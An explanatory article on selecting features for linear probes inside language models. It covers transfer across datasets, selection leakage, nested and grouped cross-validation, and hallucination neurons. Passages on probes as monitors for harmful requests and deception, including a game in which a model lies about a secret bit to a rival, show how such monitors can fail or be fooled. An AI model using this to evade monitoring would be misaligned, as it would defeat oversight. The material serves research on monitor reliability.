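# Do features selected on one dataset stay informative on others? Transfer and leakage in feature selection for probes

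## Features, probes and three ways a selection can carry over

Feature selection for probes is a technique in interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. A researcher runs a language model on two groups of texts, such as harmful and harmless requests, records the model's internal activity on each text, and looks for the few internal quantities that best separate the groups. The researcher then trains a small classifier, called a probe, on those quantities to sort new texts. A probe needs little computation compared with the large model it runs beside, so researchers have proposed using probes to monitor for harmful requests, hallucinated answers and deception. But a monitor has to work on texts unlike those used to select its inputs, and a good score on the original dataset does not show that the selected quantities will still separate the groups in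 new texts.

### What a probe works on

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream holds the sum of what the earlier layers produced. Most of a model's parameters are in its multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. These multiply the vector by a learned matrix, pass each resulting number through a fixed nonlinear function, and add a weighted combination of the results to the stream. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "neuron" only for one of the numbers that the nonlinear function outputs. The smallest model in the study has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000.

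Some neurons track one recognisable property of the text. Gurnee and colleagues found one that is active almost only on French. Many others respond to a jumble of unrelated phrases, because a model has to represent more properties than it has neurons. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo the mixing. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a handful of active components out of a much larger dictionary. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, write its two steps as

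$$f(x) = \sigma(xW_e + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = f(x)W_d + b_d$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that leaves most entries of $f(x)$ at zero, and training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ towards $x$. Each entry of $f(x)$ is an SAE latent.

The field has no settled definition of "feature". For selection, a broad definition works best, in which a feature is any number that a researcher can read from inside a model and give to a probe, such as a neuron's activation, an SAE latent or the projection of the residual stream onto a direction. Since a text has many tokens, the researcher also has to choose which value to use, usually the one at the last token or the average over the text.

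The probe is nearly always a logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and an intercept, and converts the total to a probability. A dense probe uses every dimension of the activation vector, while a $k$-sparse probe uses only $k$ selected features.

The usual measure of a probe is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, with ties counted as one half. For example, ten harmful and ten harmless requests make a hundred pairs, and if the harmful request scores higher in 79 of them, the AUROC is 0.79. A perfect ranking gives 1.0, chance gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negative examples higher than positive ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold at which a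 monitor would raise an alarm, so a probe can keep its AUROC on new data even when its old threshold becomes useless.

Researchers normally shuffle one dataset, train on one part and test on the rest. This test is in-distribution because the training and test examples come from the same distribution. An out-of-distribution test uses examples from a different distribution. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), a study of probes for model uncertainty, distinguishes transfer to a different dataset for the same task (training on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, testing on the science questions of SciQ) from transfer to a different task. It found that probes scored clearly lower on transfer than in-distribution, and that the drop was larger across tasks.

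### Choosing a few features out of thousands

There are more than $10^{22}$ ways to pick 10 features out of 768, the width of a small model's activation vector, and an SAE may have a million latents to choose from. Finding the best subset is computationally intractable in general, so researchers use selection rules that approximate it.

The simplest rule compares averages. For feature $j$, take the mean over the $n_1$ positive training examples and the mean over the $n_0$ negative ones, and compute the absolute difference:

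$$d_j = \left|\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1} x_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=0} x_{ij}\right|$$

The $k$ features with the largest $d_j$ form the selection. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, use this rule on SAE latents. Chen and colleagues leave out the absolute value, which favours latents that are more active in the positive class. Either way the rule looks at one feature at a time, and it favours features that happen to have a large numerical range. An ANOVA F-score corrects for range by dividing the squared difference by the variance within the classes, $s_j^2$:

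$$F_j = \frac{n_1 n_0}{n_1+n_0}\cdot\frac{d_j^2}{s_j^2}$$

The other main rule trains a probe on all candidate features at once and charges it for every unit of weight. With labels $\tilde{y}_i$ of $+1$ and $-1$, the training procedure minimises

$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-\tilde{y}_i\,\theta^\top x_i}\right) + \lambda\sum_j |\theta_j|$$

and the features with non-zero weights $\theta_j$ form the selection. The second term is the L1 penalty. Its slope is $\lambda$ however small the weight has become, so a feature that cannot reduce the classification loss at a rate of at least $\lambda$ ends at exactly zero. (A penalty on squared weights flattens out near zero and leaves a crowd of tiny weights instead.) The researcher controls the number of features only indirectly, by raising or lowering $\lambda$.

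*H-Neurons* (2025), a search for neurons associated with hallucination, uses this rule on the hypothesis that a sparse subset of neurons drives the behaviour. A strong enough penalty returns a short list whether or not that hypothesis is true, so a short list is not evidence for it. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that L1 selection picks representatives from clusters of correlated neurons, so a neuron missing from the list may still be informative.

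Ranking neurons by their relevance to a property predates these studies. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared a ranking by mean differences with two rankings derived from probes. Gurnee and colleagues then developed k-sparse probing of neurons into a general tool and tested over 100 properties of text across seven models. They reviewed the rules already in use (mean differences, mutual information, L1 weights) and added two of their own, one of which finds a provably optimal subset when $k$ is small. For every rule, they retrained a logistic regression on only the $k$ chosen neurons. Selection and weighting are therefore separate steps, and a change of dataset can spoil one without spoiling the other.

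### Three questions about carrying over

Suppose a researcher selects $k$ features on a source dataset, trains a probe on them there, and then moves to a target dataset. The claim that the selection "generalises" can mean any of three things, and papers often don't distinguish them.

Transfer with fixed weights means that the trained probe works on the target unchanged. A monitor needs this kind of transfer when there are no labelled examples from the setting where it will run.

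A selection transfers with refitted weights if the selected features still carry information about the label when the researcher learns new weights for them on target training data. An earlier example from image classification is *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), which keeps a network's learned features and fits only a new final layer. A good refitted score should be compared with the score of the same kind of probe on $k$ random features, because a flexible enough probe may extract some information about the label from almost any set of features. Antverg and Belinkov found cases in which one type of probe did better with randomly ranked neurons than another type did with its own ranking.

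Selection overlap is the extent to which a new selection on the target dataset would pick the same features. Antverg and Belinkov ranked the 768 dimensions of a multilingual model by how well they separate singular from plural, once for Spanish and once for French. The two top-100 lists shared 70 dimensions, while two random lists would share about 13. Their Jaccard similarity (shared features divided by all features in either list) is 70/130, or 0.54, compared with roughly 0.07 by chance.

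Testing a selection with the old probe weights and testing it with retrained weights can give different results. *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* (2026) probes a model of monitoring data from computer systems. On two external collections, its probe, applied without refitting, did worse than always predicting the mean. The paper concludes only that the fitted weights and scaling did not carry over, because nobody had refitted a probe on the external data to check whether the information was there. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) is equally cautious about frozen probes that scored 20.6–28.9% on fresh text with numbered sentences and 11.1–12.2% on the same text without the numbers. Chen and colleagues ran both tests on one selection, but transferred it between two models rather than two datasets. With retrained weights, the transferred latents were nearly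 as accurate as latents selected directly in the second model, and with the old weights they still beat chance on most tasks.

Overlap between selections is an even looser guide to whether they carry over. Two selections can share no features and perform equally well if one contains near-duplicates of the other's features. The source selection may also miss features that work well on the target. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) found this for latents that separate answerable from unanswerable questions.

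### A feature that changes sign

A single hypothetical feature, A, shows how far the answers can diverge. Its values in each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On the source dataset, the positive class has a mean 1.14 higher than the negative class. The AUROC is therefore $\Phi(1.14/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.79$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and the probe learns a positive weight.

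On the target dataset, the two classes' distributions of A swap, so the positive class now has the lower mean by the same 1.14. The old probe still gives higher scores to higher values of A, so it now misranks every pair it would have ranked correctly, and its AUROC is 1 − 0.79 = 0.21. A is still informative, and refitting the probe on target data turns the weight negative and returns the AUROC to 0.79. A new selection by absolute mean difference would also pick A again, since $d_j$ is 1.14 on both datasets.

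If a feature B matches A at the source but has the same distribution in both classes at the target, no weight on B can make it separate the classes there.

| Feature | Source | Target, fixed weights | Target, refitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, sign reverses | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| B, uninformative at the target | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When a probe uses a single feature, a fixed-weight AUROC far below 0.5 shows that the feature's sign has reversed. When a probe uses several features, a reversal can leave the AUROC at chance even though the features are as informative as before. For example, a probe might combine A, which reverses at the target, with an independent feature C that is just as strong and keeps its sign. The pair reaches an AUROC of 0.87 at the source. At the target, the contributions of A and C cancel under the old weights and the AUROC is exactly 0.50, but a refitted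 probe reaches 0.87 again.

Reversals of this kind occur in real models. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes a direction in activation space that points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones, and a second, general direction that points the same way for both. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two directions, which explains why it generalises poorly to negations. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) summarises this geometry in one number, the alignment $\alpha$ between the directions that separate the classes in two contexts. At $\alpha = 1$ the contexts share the direction, at 0 the directions are perpendicular, and below 0 the transferred probe points the wrong way.

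*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports an extreme case. A model plays a game in which it should tell a secret bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival. Probes trained only on ally trials scored 0.006 at detecting the true bit on rival trials, while probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. This shows that the bit was recoverable on rival trials. It doesn't show why the ally-only probes reversed the answer, because the other probes had about twice as many training examples and had seen labelled rival trials. The probes trained on both kinds of trial also differed from the ally-only probes by more than a flipped sign.

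Refitting helps only when the new training data resemble the test data. In the same game, Jayabahu varied the system prompt. For one variant, a probe refitted on that variant's ally trials scored 0.080 on its rival trials, while a probe fitted on another prompt and kept frozen scored 0.986. Both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials, where the true bit and the answer the game calls for are the same. A probe therefore cannot learn which of the two to track from ally data alone, however much there is. Jayabahu recommends reporting frozen and refitted scores side by side.

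Flipping a backward score after seeing the test result is a small instance of selection leakage, the use of test labels in decisions that the test should judge. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) uses nine features that give an AUROC of 0.644 on hate speech under a classifier trained with labels and 0.444 under a fixed distance score. Saghir points out that choosing the sign on the test labels measures how separable the classes are but does not evaluate the detector as specified.

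### Noise and spurious correlation

A feature can look good at the source for two bad reasons, and different tests expose them.

Some latents are selected because of noise, meaning that they match the label in the training examples only by chance. If a meaningless latent has a one in a thousand chance of passing a rule's cut-off, about 16 out of 16,000 such latents will pass. Their scores fall to 0.5 on new examples from the same source, so an ordinary held-out split detects them, as long as the held-out examples weren't used in the selection.

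A spurious correlation is a real pattern in the source dataset that has nothing to do with the intended concept. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, in part from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. A held-out split from the same hospitals would not reveal this error, because it contains the same tokens. Revealing it requires a dataset in which the token no longer correlates with the disease. Datasets for probes can lead to the same error. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a search for a "politician" neuron that contrasts politicians' names with random tokens.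 A neuron that responds to people in general would do well, even on held-out examples, unless the negatives included people who are not politicians.

Testing on a second dataset doesn't help if it has the same quirk as the first. Sometimes a researcher can build a better second dataset by resampling the first. Saghir resampled a collection of text messages so that spam and normal messages had similar lengths, and the AUROC of one anomaly score fell from 0.919 to 0.530.

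Refitting does not reliably detect spurious correlation either. If pneumonia were rarer in the new scans that contain the metal token, a refitted probe would give the token a negative weight and score well again. Similarly, feature A's refitted AUROC of 0.79 shows that the feature separates the target's classes, but not what it represents.

Failure on another dataset also doesn't prove that a feature was spurious. Kantamneni and colleagues consider two hypotheses for why SAE probes do badly on shifted data. The latents may reflect accidental patterns in the training set, or they may represent the right concept but not be robust to the shift. For example, a latent that is active on the English phrase "living room" is a sound basis for detecting that phrase, but it may not activate on translations of the same sentences.

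## Choosing features before splitting the data

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) illustrates how noise features can appear predictive on held-out data when the held-out labels helped to choose them. Its example has 60 observations with random labels, 30 positive and 30 negative, and 10,000 variables of pure noise. In the flawed analysis, a researcher ranks all the variables by how well they separate the 60 labels, keeps the best few, and then runs tenfold cross-validation on a linear classifier that uses only those. The classifier gets 56 of the 60 observations right (93.3%). In the sound analysis, the researcher repeats the ranking for every fold, using only the training observations, and the classifier gets 31 right (51.7%), which is close to chance.

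Baygin and colleagues chose these counts in advance as a teaching example, rather than getting them from an analysis they ran. The counts are still realistic, since the calculation below gives about 92% for the same set-up.

Choosing genes on the full labelled dataset before cross-validation can make even random data look highly predictive. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) described this problem in gene-expression studies, which have tens of patients and thousands of genes. Researchers still publish results with this mistake. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, describe a prominent 2017 study that claimed to predict suicidal thoughts in young people. When other researchers corrected the leakage in its feature selection, no predictive power remained. The paper, now retracted, had been cited 254 times.

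### Why the folds don't catch it

Suppose a researcher ranks thousands of noise variables on 100 examples, 50 from each class. The top-ranked variables are those whose class averages happen to differ most.

The researcher now divides the examples into ten folds, each with five examples per class. The difference between the class averages in the full sample is the mean of the differences in the ten folds, so a variable with a large difference overall has, on average, the same large difference in each fold, including the held-out one. The classifier learns from nine folds that high values of the variable go with the positive class, and in the tenth fold they usually do. The classifier was not trained on the tenth fold's labels, but the ranking used them, and it favored variables whose chance differences in that fold had the same direction as in the other nine.

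If the researcher ranks the variables on only nine folds, the selected variables still look good on those 90 examples. But that is due to chance, so on the ten held-out examples the expected difference is zero and the expected AUROC is 0.5.

Mateos-Pérez, Dadar and colleagues (2018), in *Structural neuroimaging as clinical predictor*, give a rule of thumb that a test example's label should be used only to measure the trained model's accuracy. Selecting features with a t-test on the whole sample breaks this rule, even if every later step is correct.

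### The size of the effect for probes

A language model has far more than 10,000 candidate features. Suppose a researcher has $m = 348{,}160$ features, a number within the range of neuron counts in the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied. Suppose also that the features are independent of one another, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and unrelated to the label.

With $n$ examples per class, the difference between a feature's two class averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.2 for $n = 50$. The expected number of features whose difference exceeds $z$ standard errors in either direction is $2m(1-\Phi(z))$. The largest difference lies near the value of $z$ at which this expected number equals one:

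$$1-\Phi(z) = \frac{1}{2 \times 348{,}160} \approx 1.44\times 10^{-6}, \qquad z \approx 4.7$$

The best feature therefore has an apparent difference of about 4.7 × 0.2 = 0.94 standard deviations. Its apparent AUROC is $\Phi(0.94/\sqrt{2}) = \Phi(0.66) \approx 0.75$, nearly as high as that of the informative feature A in the earlier example.

Combining several such features makes matters much worse. The tenth-largest difference is still about 4.2 standard errors, or 0.84 standard deviations. When features are independent, the best weighted sum of them separates the classes by

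$$D = \sqrt{\sum_j d_j^2} \approx \sqrt{7.6} \approx 2.76$$

standard deviations, and the apparent AUROC is $\Phi(2.76/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.97$. This assumes ideal weights. A probe that has to learn its weights from the training folds does slightly worse.

More examples shrink the standard error and with it the illusion. The honest score is 0.50 in every row of the table.

| Examples per class | Standard error | Largest mean difference | Apparent AUROC, best feature | Apparent AUROC, best ten |
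|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Having a thousand examples per class does not fully prevent inflated scores, because keeping the best 100 features instead of the best ten still gives an apparent AUROC of about 0.89.

Reducing the number of candidate features by a factor of about 450, to 768, helps only a little. The largest difference is still about 3.2 standard errors, and with 50 examples per class, the apparent AUROC of the best single feature falls only from 0.75 to 0.68.

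The same formulas reproduce the teaching example. With 30 observations per class and 10,000 variables, the ten best variables have a combined separation of about 2.9 standard deviations. A threshold halfway between the classes then gives an accuracy of $\Phi(2.9/2)$, or roughly 92%.

Many neurons respond to the same things, so real features are correlated and the effective number of candidates is smaller than the actual number. If 348,160 correlated features behaved like 10,000 independent ones, the best single AUROC would be 0.71 instead of 0.75. Correlation has a larger effect on the combined score, since combining ten near-copies of a feature that scored well by chance improves little on the original. The normal distribution is also a poor description of SAE latents, which are zero on most texts. A latent that is active on three positive examples and nothing else has an AUROC of only 0.53,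 however strong its activations. The figures in the table are therefore more like upper estimates for neurons and SAE latents than predictions.

Leakage in the source dataset also distorts conclusions about transfer. If a researcher uses all the source labels to pick ten noise features, the probe scores about 0.97 on the source and 0.50 on any target. The features had no signal to transfer, but the researcher may mistake the drop for a failure to generalise and look for a difference between the datasets to explain it.

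### Evidence from real data

Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, measured the effect of choosing features before splitting the data. They used a public Parkinson's disease dataset with blood samples from 40 patients and 19 controls, and 22,277 gene-expression measurements for each person. They ranked the measurements by a t-statistic (the difference between the group means divided by its standard error), kept the top 50 and trained a penalised logistic regression. In one version they ranked the measurements using all 59 people, and in the other they used only the training folds. The folds and the model were the same in both.

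Ranking features on everyone gave an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.711 when ranking within the training folds (a difference of 0.287, 95% confidence interval 0.096 to 0.477). A random forest, which combines many decision trees, showed a similar gap (0.963 against 0.747), so the problem does not depend on the type of classifier. By the arithmetic above, 50 independent noise features would separate 40 people from 19 almost perfectly, so the score of 0.998 is not evidence that the blood samples contain a signal. The score of 0.711 is some evidence of one.

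Datta and Miranda Soberanis also selected features by variance, without using the labels. Selecting on the full dataset (0.502 with 50 features) instead of the training folds (0.518) made no difference, so they conclude that the labels cause the inflation. This is plausible, but the comparison is a weak test of it because the classifier performed at chance in both versions. With 1,000 features chosen by variance, the penalty had shrunk every weight to zero, so the classifier gave everyone the same score and had no performance to inflate.

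In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) provides better evidence on label-free steps by comparing flawed and correct versions of the same analyses on 2,047 tabular datasets. Steps such as rescaling the features on the full dataset changed the AUROC by about 0.005 or less in nearly every case, and the one larger change was a small loss. Baygin and colleagues warn that such steps can leak too, and give an example in which accuracy falls from 88.3% to 82.5% after the correction, but they constructed it with small, strongly shifted batches to show the mechanism. A probing study should still compute its scaling on only the training examples, which takes no extra work, but a mistake there is unlikely to make a chance-level result look like a real finding.

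Roth found that selecting features with labels before the split raised AUROC by an average of only 0.001 on 72 datasets with fewer features than examples. On 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten examples, the average increase was 0.018, and it reached 0.10 where features and examples were about equal in number. Probing is far outside that range, since 348,160 neurons and 100 examples give nearly 3,500 features per example. The small averages from ordinary tabular datasets therefore don't show that selecting before the split is safe for probes.

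Roth found a larger effect from choosing a model by its test score. For each dataset, Roth drew ten configurations at random from a pool of 19 and reported the one that did best on the test set. Compared with picking a configuration at random, this raised the reported AUROC by 0.040 on average, and it raised it on 92% of the datasets.

Part of that gain is real, because some configurations are better than others. Roth estimated the part due to luck by measuring the gain from picking the best of ten random seeds. By this estimate, luck accounts for 88% of the gain at 2,000 examples and 10% at 10,000. The split is rough, because the gain from seeds falls from 0.059 to 0.007 between 2,000 and 5,000 examples, much faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ decline that Roth expects, and the set of datasets also changes at that point. The gain should also average zero when there is only one configuration to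 choose from, but Roth reports −0.021. The figure of 0.040 is best read as an order of magnitude.

### How test labels get into a probing study

Ranking features on the whole dataset before splitting it is the most direct way to leak test data into feature selection. This is an easy mistake in interpretability work because finding the features is often the goal, and the probe comes later as a check. For example, a researcher might compare activations on all the harmful and harmless requests, find 20 neurons that differ strongly between the two, and then split the same requests to test a probe on those neurons.

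Choices about the set-up are harder to notice. A researcher who tries every layer and two token positions, or several SAEs, and reports the best test score has used the test labels to choose. Baygin and colleagues calculate that if 50 candidates all have a true accuracy of 86% and their scores are independent, the best score on a 200-example test set will average 91.2%. A sweep over 25 layers and two token positions gives 50 candidates. Neighbouring layers tend to succeed and fail on the same examples, so the gain from picking the best score would be smaller, but not zero.

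Apicella and colleagues object to calling this leakage. They argue that no information from the test set reaches the training stage, so the problem is a bias in the evaluation caused by multiple comparisons. The distinction matters when looking for the fault, because inspecting the training code would reveal nothing wrong. The reported score is inflated either way.

Related examples on both sides of the split are another route. Datasets for probes often contain several versions of one question, or hundreds of prompts made from a handful of templates. If paraphrases of a harmful request appear in both the training and the test set, features that respond to its topic will do well on the test set without representing harm. (When every question appears once in each class, splitting the pair can lower the score instead, because a probe that has learned the question will give its twin the wrong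 label.)

Transfer studies can also leak information from the target labels. Suppose a researcher selects features on the source dataset, gets a poor score on the target, and tries other values of $k$ until the target score improves. The target labels have then influenced the selection. Using target labels to choose features is legitimate if the researcher reports the result as a target-selected ceiling and not as transfer. The source and target datasets may also overlap. Apicella and colleagues describe a medical case in which some of the people whose scans were used to pre-train a model reappear in the test data. The same problem arises for probes when two benchmarks draw on the same bank of questions.

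### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation repeats the whole search, including feature selection, inside each training set, for example with ten outer folds and five inner folds.

1. Set one outer fold aside.
2. Divide the remaining examples into five inner folds. For each candidate setting (a layer, a number of features, a penalty), select the features and train the probe on four inner folds, score it on the fifth, and rotate until each inner fold has served once as the test.
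3. Take the setting with the best average inner score. With that setting, select the features and train the probe afresh on all the examples outside the outer fold.
4. Score this probe once on the outer fold.
5. Repeat for the other outer folds and combine the scores.

With 20 candidate settings, this takes 10 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 1,010 fits. That would be too many for a large network but is manageable for logistic regressions on a few features. The researcher has to run the language model only once, because its activations do not depend on the labels. The same is true of an SAE trained without labels. With plenty of data, a single split into training, validation and test sets serves the same purpose with less computation, as long as the researcher makes all choices using the training and validation sets and evaluates on the test set only once.

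The nested score measures the selection procedure rather than any particular list of features, because each outer fold produces its own list. A good score is therefore not enough to support a claim about specific neurons. In another analysis of the blood data, Datta and Miranda Soberanis selected 50 measurements in each of 15 training folds, and only 19 appeared in at least half of the selections.

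Nested cross-validation also can't correct for decisions that the researcher made outside the loop. If an earlier paper picked layer 20 because it worked best on the same dataset, a nested analysis of layer 20 still depends on that choice. And if the researcher looks at the outer scores, revises the method and reruns the analysis, the outer folds are now being used to choose the method.

### Grouped splits

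A grouped split keeps related examples in the same fold, such as all versions of a question or all prompts from a template. The right grouping depends on what will be new when somebody uses the probe, so examples should be grouped by question if the probe is meant for new questions and by template if it is meant for new templates.

Another of Datta and Miranda Soberanis's datasets has 195 voice recordings from 32 people, six or seven from each. When recordings from one person could fall on both sides of the split, the AUROC for detecting Parkinson's disease was 0.892. Keeping each person's recordings together lowered it to 0.693, with the same model and number of folds. In a third dataset, with about 140 recordings from each of 42 patients, a model that seemed to predict symptom severity did no better on new patients than predicting the average.

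Groups also change the arithmetic for noise features. Baygin and colleagues give an approximate formula for the number of independent examples in a dataset of $N$ examples with $\bar m$ per group and a correlation of $\rho$ within groups:

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1+(\bar m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose each class has 1,000 prompts, consisting of 20 paraphrases of each of 50 questions, and a feature's values for paraphrases of the same question have a correlation of 0.6. The effective sample size is then 1,000 / 12.4, or about 81 per class. At that size, the best of 348,160 noise features has an apparent AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.56 for 1,000 independent prompts per class. Nearly all of this chance difference between the classes comes from which questions each class contains, so it reappears in held-out paraphrases of the same questions. Nested cross-validation that splits by prompt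 will therefore still make the feature look informative, and its AUROC will fall to 0.5 only on new questions.

Both the inner and outer loops of a nested analysis need to keep the groups intact. If only the outer folds do, the final score is free of leakage, but the inner loop may favour settings that rely on recognising questions, resulting in a worse probe than the data allow.

Repeating grouped splits shows how much the score varies only if the folds change between repeats. Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that shuffling the rows before calling scikit-learn's GroupKFold did not change the folds, so ten apparent repeats all used the same partition.

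A grouped split prevents leakage only through groups that the researcher has identified. Near-duplicates with different group identifiers can still end up in both the training and test sets. The result is also imprecise when there are few groups, however many examples they contain. For example, ten thousand prompts from three templates provide only three tests of performance on a new template.

### Shuffling the labels

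A permutation test checks a whole pipeline by running it on labels that mean nothing. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats every step from feature selection to the final score, and does this many times. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score with the real labels and $T_b$ the score after shuffle $b$ of $B$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+\#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

For example, if 4 of 999 shuffles match or beat the real score, $p$ is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

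The shuffled scores can themselves reveal a problem in the pipeline. They average about 0.5 in a clean pipeline. In the leaky example with 50 examples per class, they would average about 0.97, because for any set of labels, the selection finds ten features that match them by chance.

The permutation test is valid only if the researcher repeats the feature selection after each shuffle of the labels. Suppose the researcher selects features once, using the real labels, and then retrains only the probe on shuffled labels. The probe scores about 0.5 with shuffled labels and 0.97 with the real ones, so the p-value is small even though the data are pure noise.

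In grouped data, such as several paraphrases of one question, shuffling labels prompt by prompt hides the leak. The paraphrases receive different labels, so recognising the question no longer helps predict the label, and scores return to chance even though the leak is still there. Shuffling labels by whole question gives all its paraphrases the same label, so the leak shows up as high scores on meaningless labels.

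A permutation test can't account for informal choices that can't be rerun, such as a researcher settling on a layer after looking at some test scores. A small p-value is evidence that the features and labels are associated in this dataset, but the association may be of any kind, and the score itself may still be inaccurate.

### Correlations that run through the whole source

Nested cross-validation, grouped splits and label shuffling can't detect a spurious correlation that runs through the whole source dataset. The correlation is present in every fold, so the inner and outer scores of nested cross-validation agree. It also holds across questions and templates, so splitting the data by question or template doesn't remove it. Shuffling the labels breaks the spurious correlation as well as any real one, so the score on the true labels still looks significant.

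The blood dataset has a correlation of this kind. Datta and Miranda Soberanis used an enrolment code in the file names to sort the samples into two recruitment waves, one with 18 patients and 18 controls and the other with 22 patients and one control. Any measurement that differs between the waves, perhaps because of how a laboratory handled the samples, therefore helps to predict the disease. To test for such differences, they trained a classifier to tell the waves apart among the 40 patients alone, where diagnosis can't help. It reached an AUROC of 0.906. They then predicted the diagnosis within the balanced wave and got 0.838, so some signal for the disease appears to remain, although with 36 people the confidence interval runs from 0.626 to 1.

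Researchers can run the same check on probes when at least one class comes from more than one place. If the harmful requests come from two collections, a researcher can test whether the selected features distinguish harmful requests in one collection from those in the other. But if all the harmful requests come from one collection and all the harmless ones from another, no analysis of the source dataset alone can separate harmfulness from origin. The researcher needs other data, such as a dataset left out of both selection and training.

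## Neurons that predict hallucination, tested across knowledge domains

A language model's false answers usually read as fluently as its true ones, so hallucination is an obvious target for probes. Two studies tested whether neurons selected to detect it stay useful on other datasets, and reached opposite conclusions. In *H-Neurons* (December 2025), Gao and colleagues selected neurons on trivia questions and found that the resulting probe also detected false answers to biomedical questions. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), Vaddi and Vaddi trained similar probes in six subject areas and found that, on average, the probes did little better than chance outside the area they were trained on.

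### Selecting neurons on trivia questions

Gao and colleagues had each model answer TriviaQA questions ten times, with some randomness in the sampling. Because a single wrong answer may be an accident of sampling, they kept only the questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times, and they dropped those it declined to answer. This left 1,000 questions of each kind. GPT-4o then marked the tokens in each response that state the answer, such as the name in "The answer is Marie Curie".

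The next step was to measure how much each neuron contributes at each token, with a score called CETT. Neuron $j$ has activation $z_{j,t}$ at token $t$ and adds the vector $z_{j,t}w_j$ to the layer's output, where $w_j$ is the neuron's column in the layer's output matrix. CETT is the length of that vector divided by the length of the layer's whole output $h_t$:

$$\mathrm{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{|z_{j,t}|\,\lVert w_j\rVert_2}{\lVert h_t\rVert_2}$$

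For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and a column of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 1. If the layer's output has length 50, the neuron's CETT is 0.02. The sign of the activation doesn't affect the score.

Gao and colleagues averaged each neuron's CETT over the answer tokens and, separately, over the rest of the response, so every response gave the probe two training examples. Only the answer tokens of false responses counted as positive. The negatives were the answer tokens of true responses and the remaining tokens of both kinds, which discourages the probe from using neurons that respond to any factual claim or to ordinary wording. (The paper's formula for the labels swaps true and false responses, but its text and the notes released with the code for *H-Neurons* both describe the version given here.)

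Gao and colleagues then used logistic regression with an L1 penalty to select neurons from the whole model. They call those with positive weights "H-Neurons", since larger contributions from them are associated with false answers. H-Neurons made up less than 0.1% of neurons in each of the six models. In Gemma-3-4B the share was 0.01% of 348,160 neurons, or about 35. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.002% of 458,752, or about nine.

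Gao and colleagues chose the penalty strength that maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out examples and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. Suppressing neurons the model needs for other purposes can lower its TriviaQA performance, so this criterion favours lists that leave them out. A researcher who only wants a detector has less reason to keep the list short. According to the code notes, an L2 penalty, which keeps every neuron, typically raises accuracy by 1–3%.

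### Transfer to other factual questions

Gao and colleagues tested the probe, with its weights fixed, on four datasets: TriviaQA, the general questions of NQ-Open, the biomedical questions of BioASQ, and their own set of questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. This time they sampled one answer per question, as in normal use, and balanced true and false responses so that chance accuracy was 50%. For comparison, they trained a probe on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives each probe's accuracy in per cent, with the random-neuron probe in brackets.

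| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
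| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

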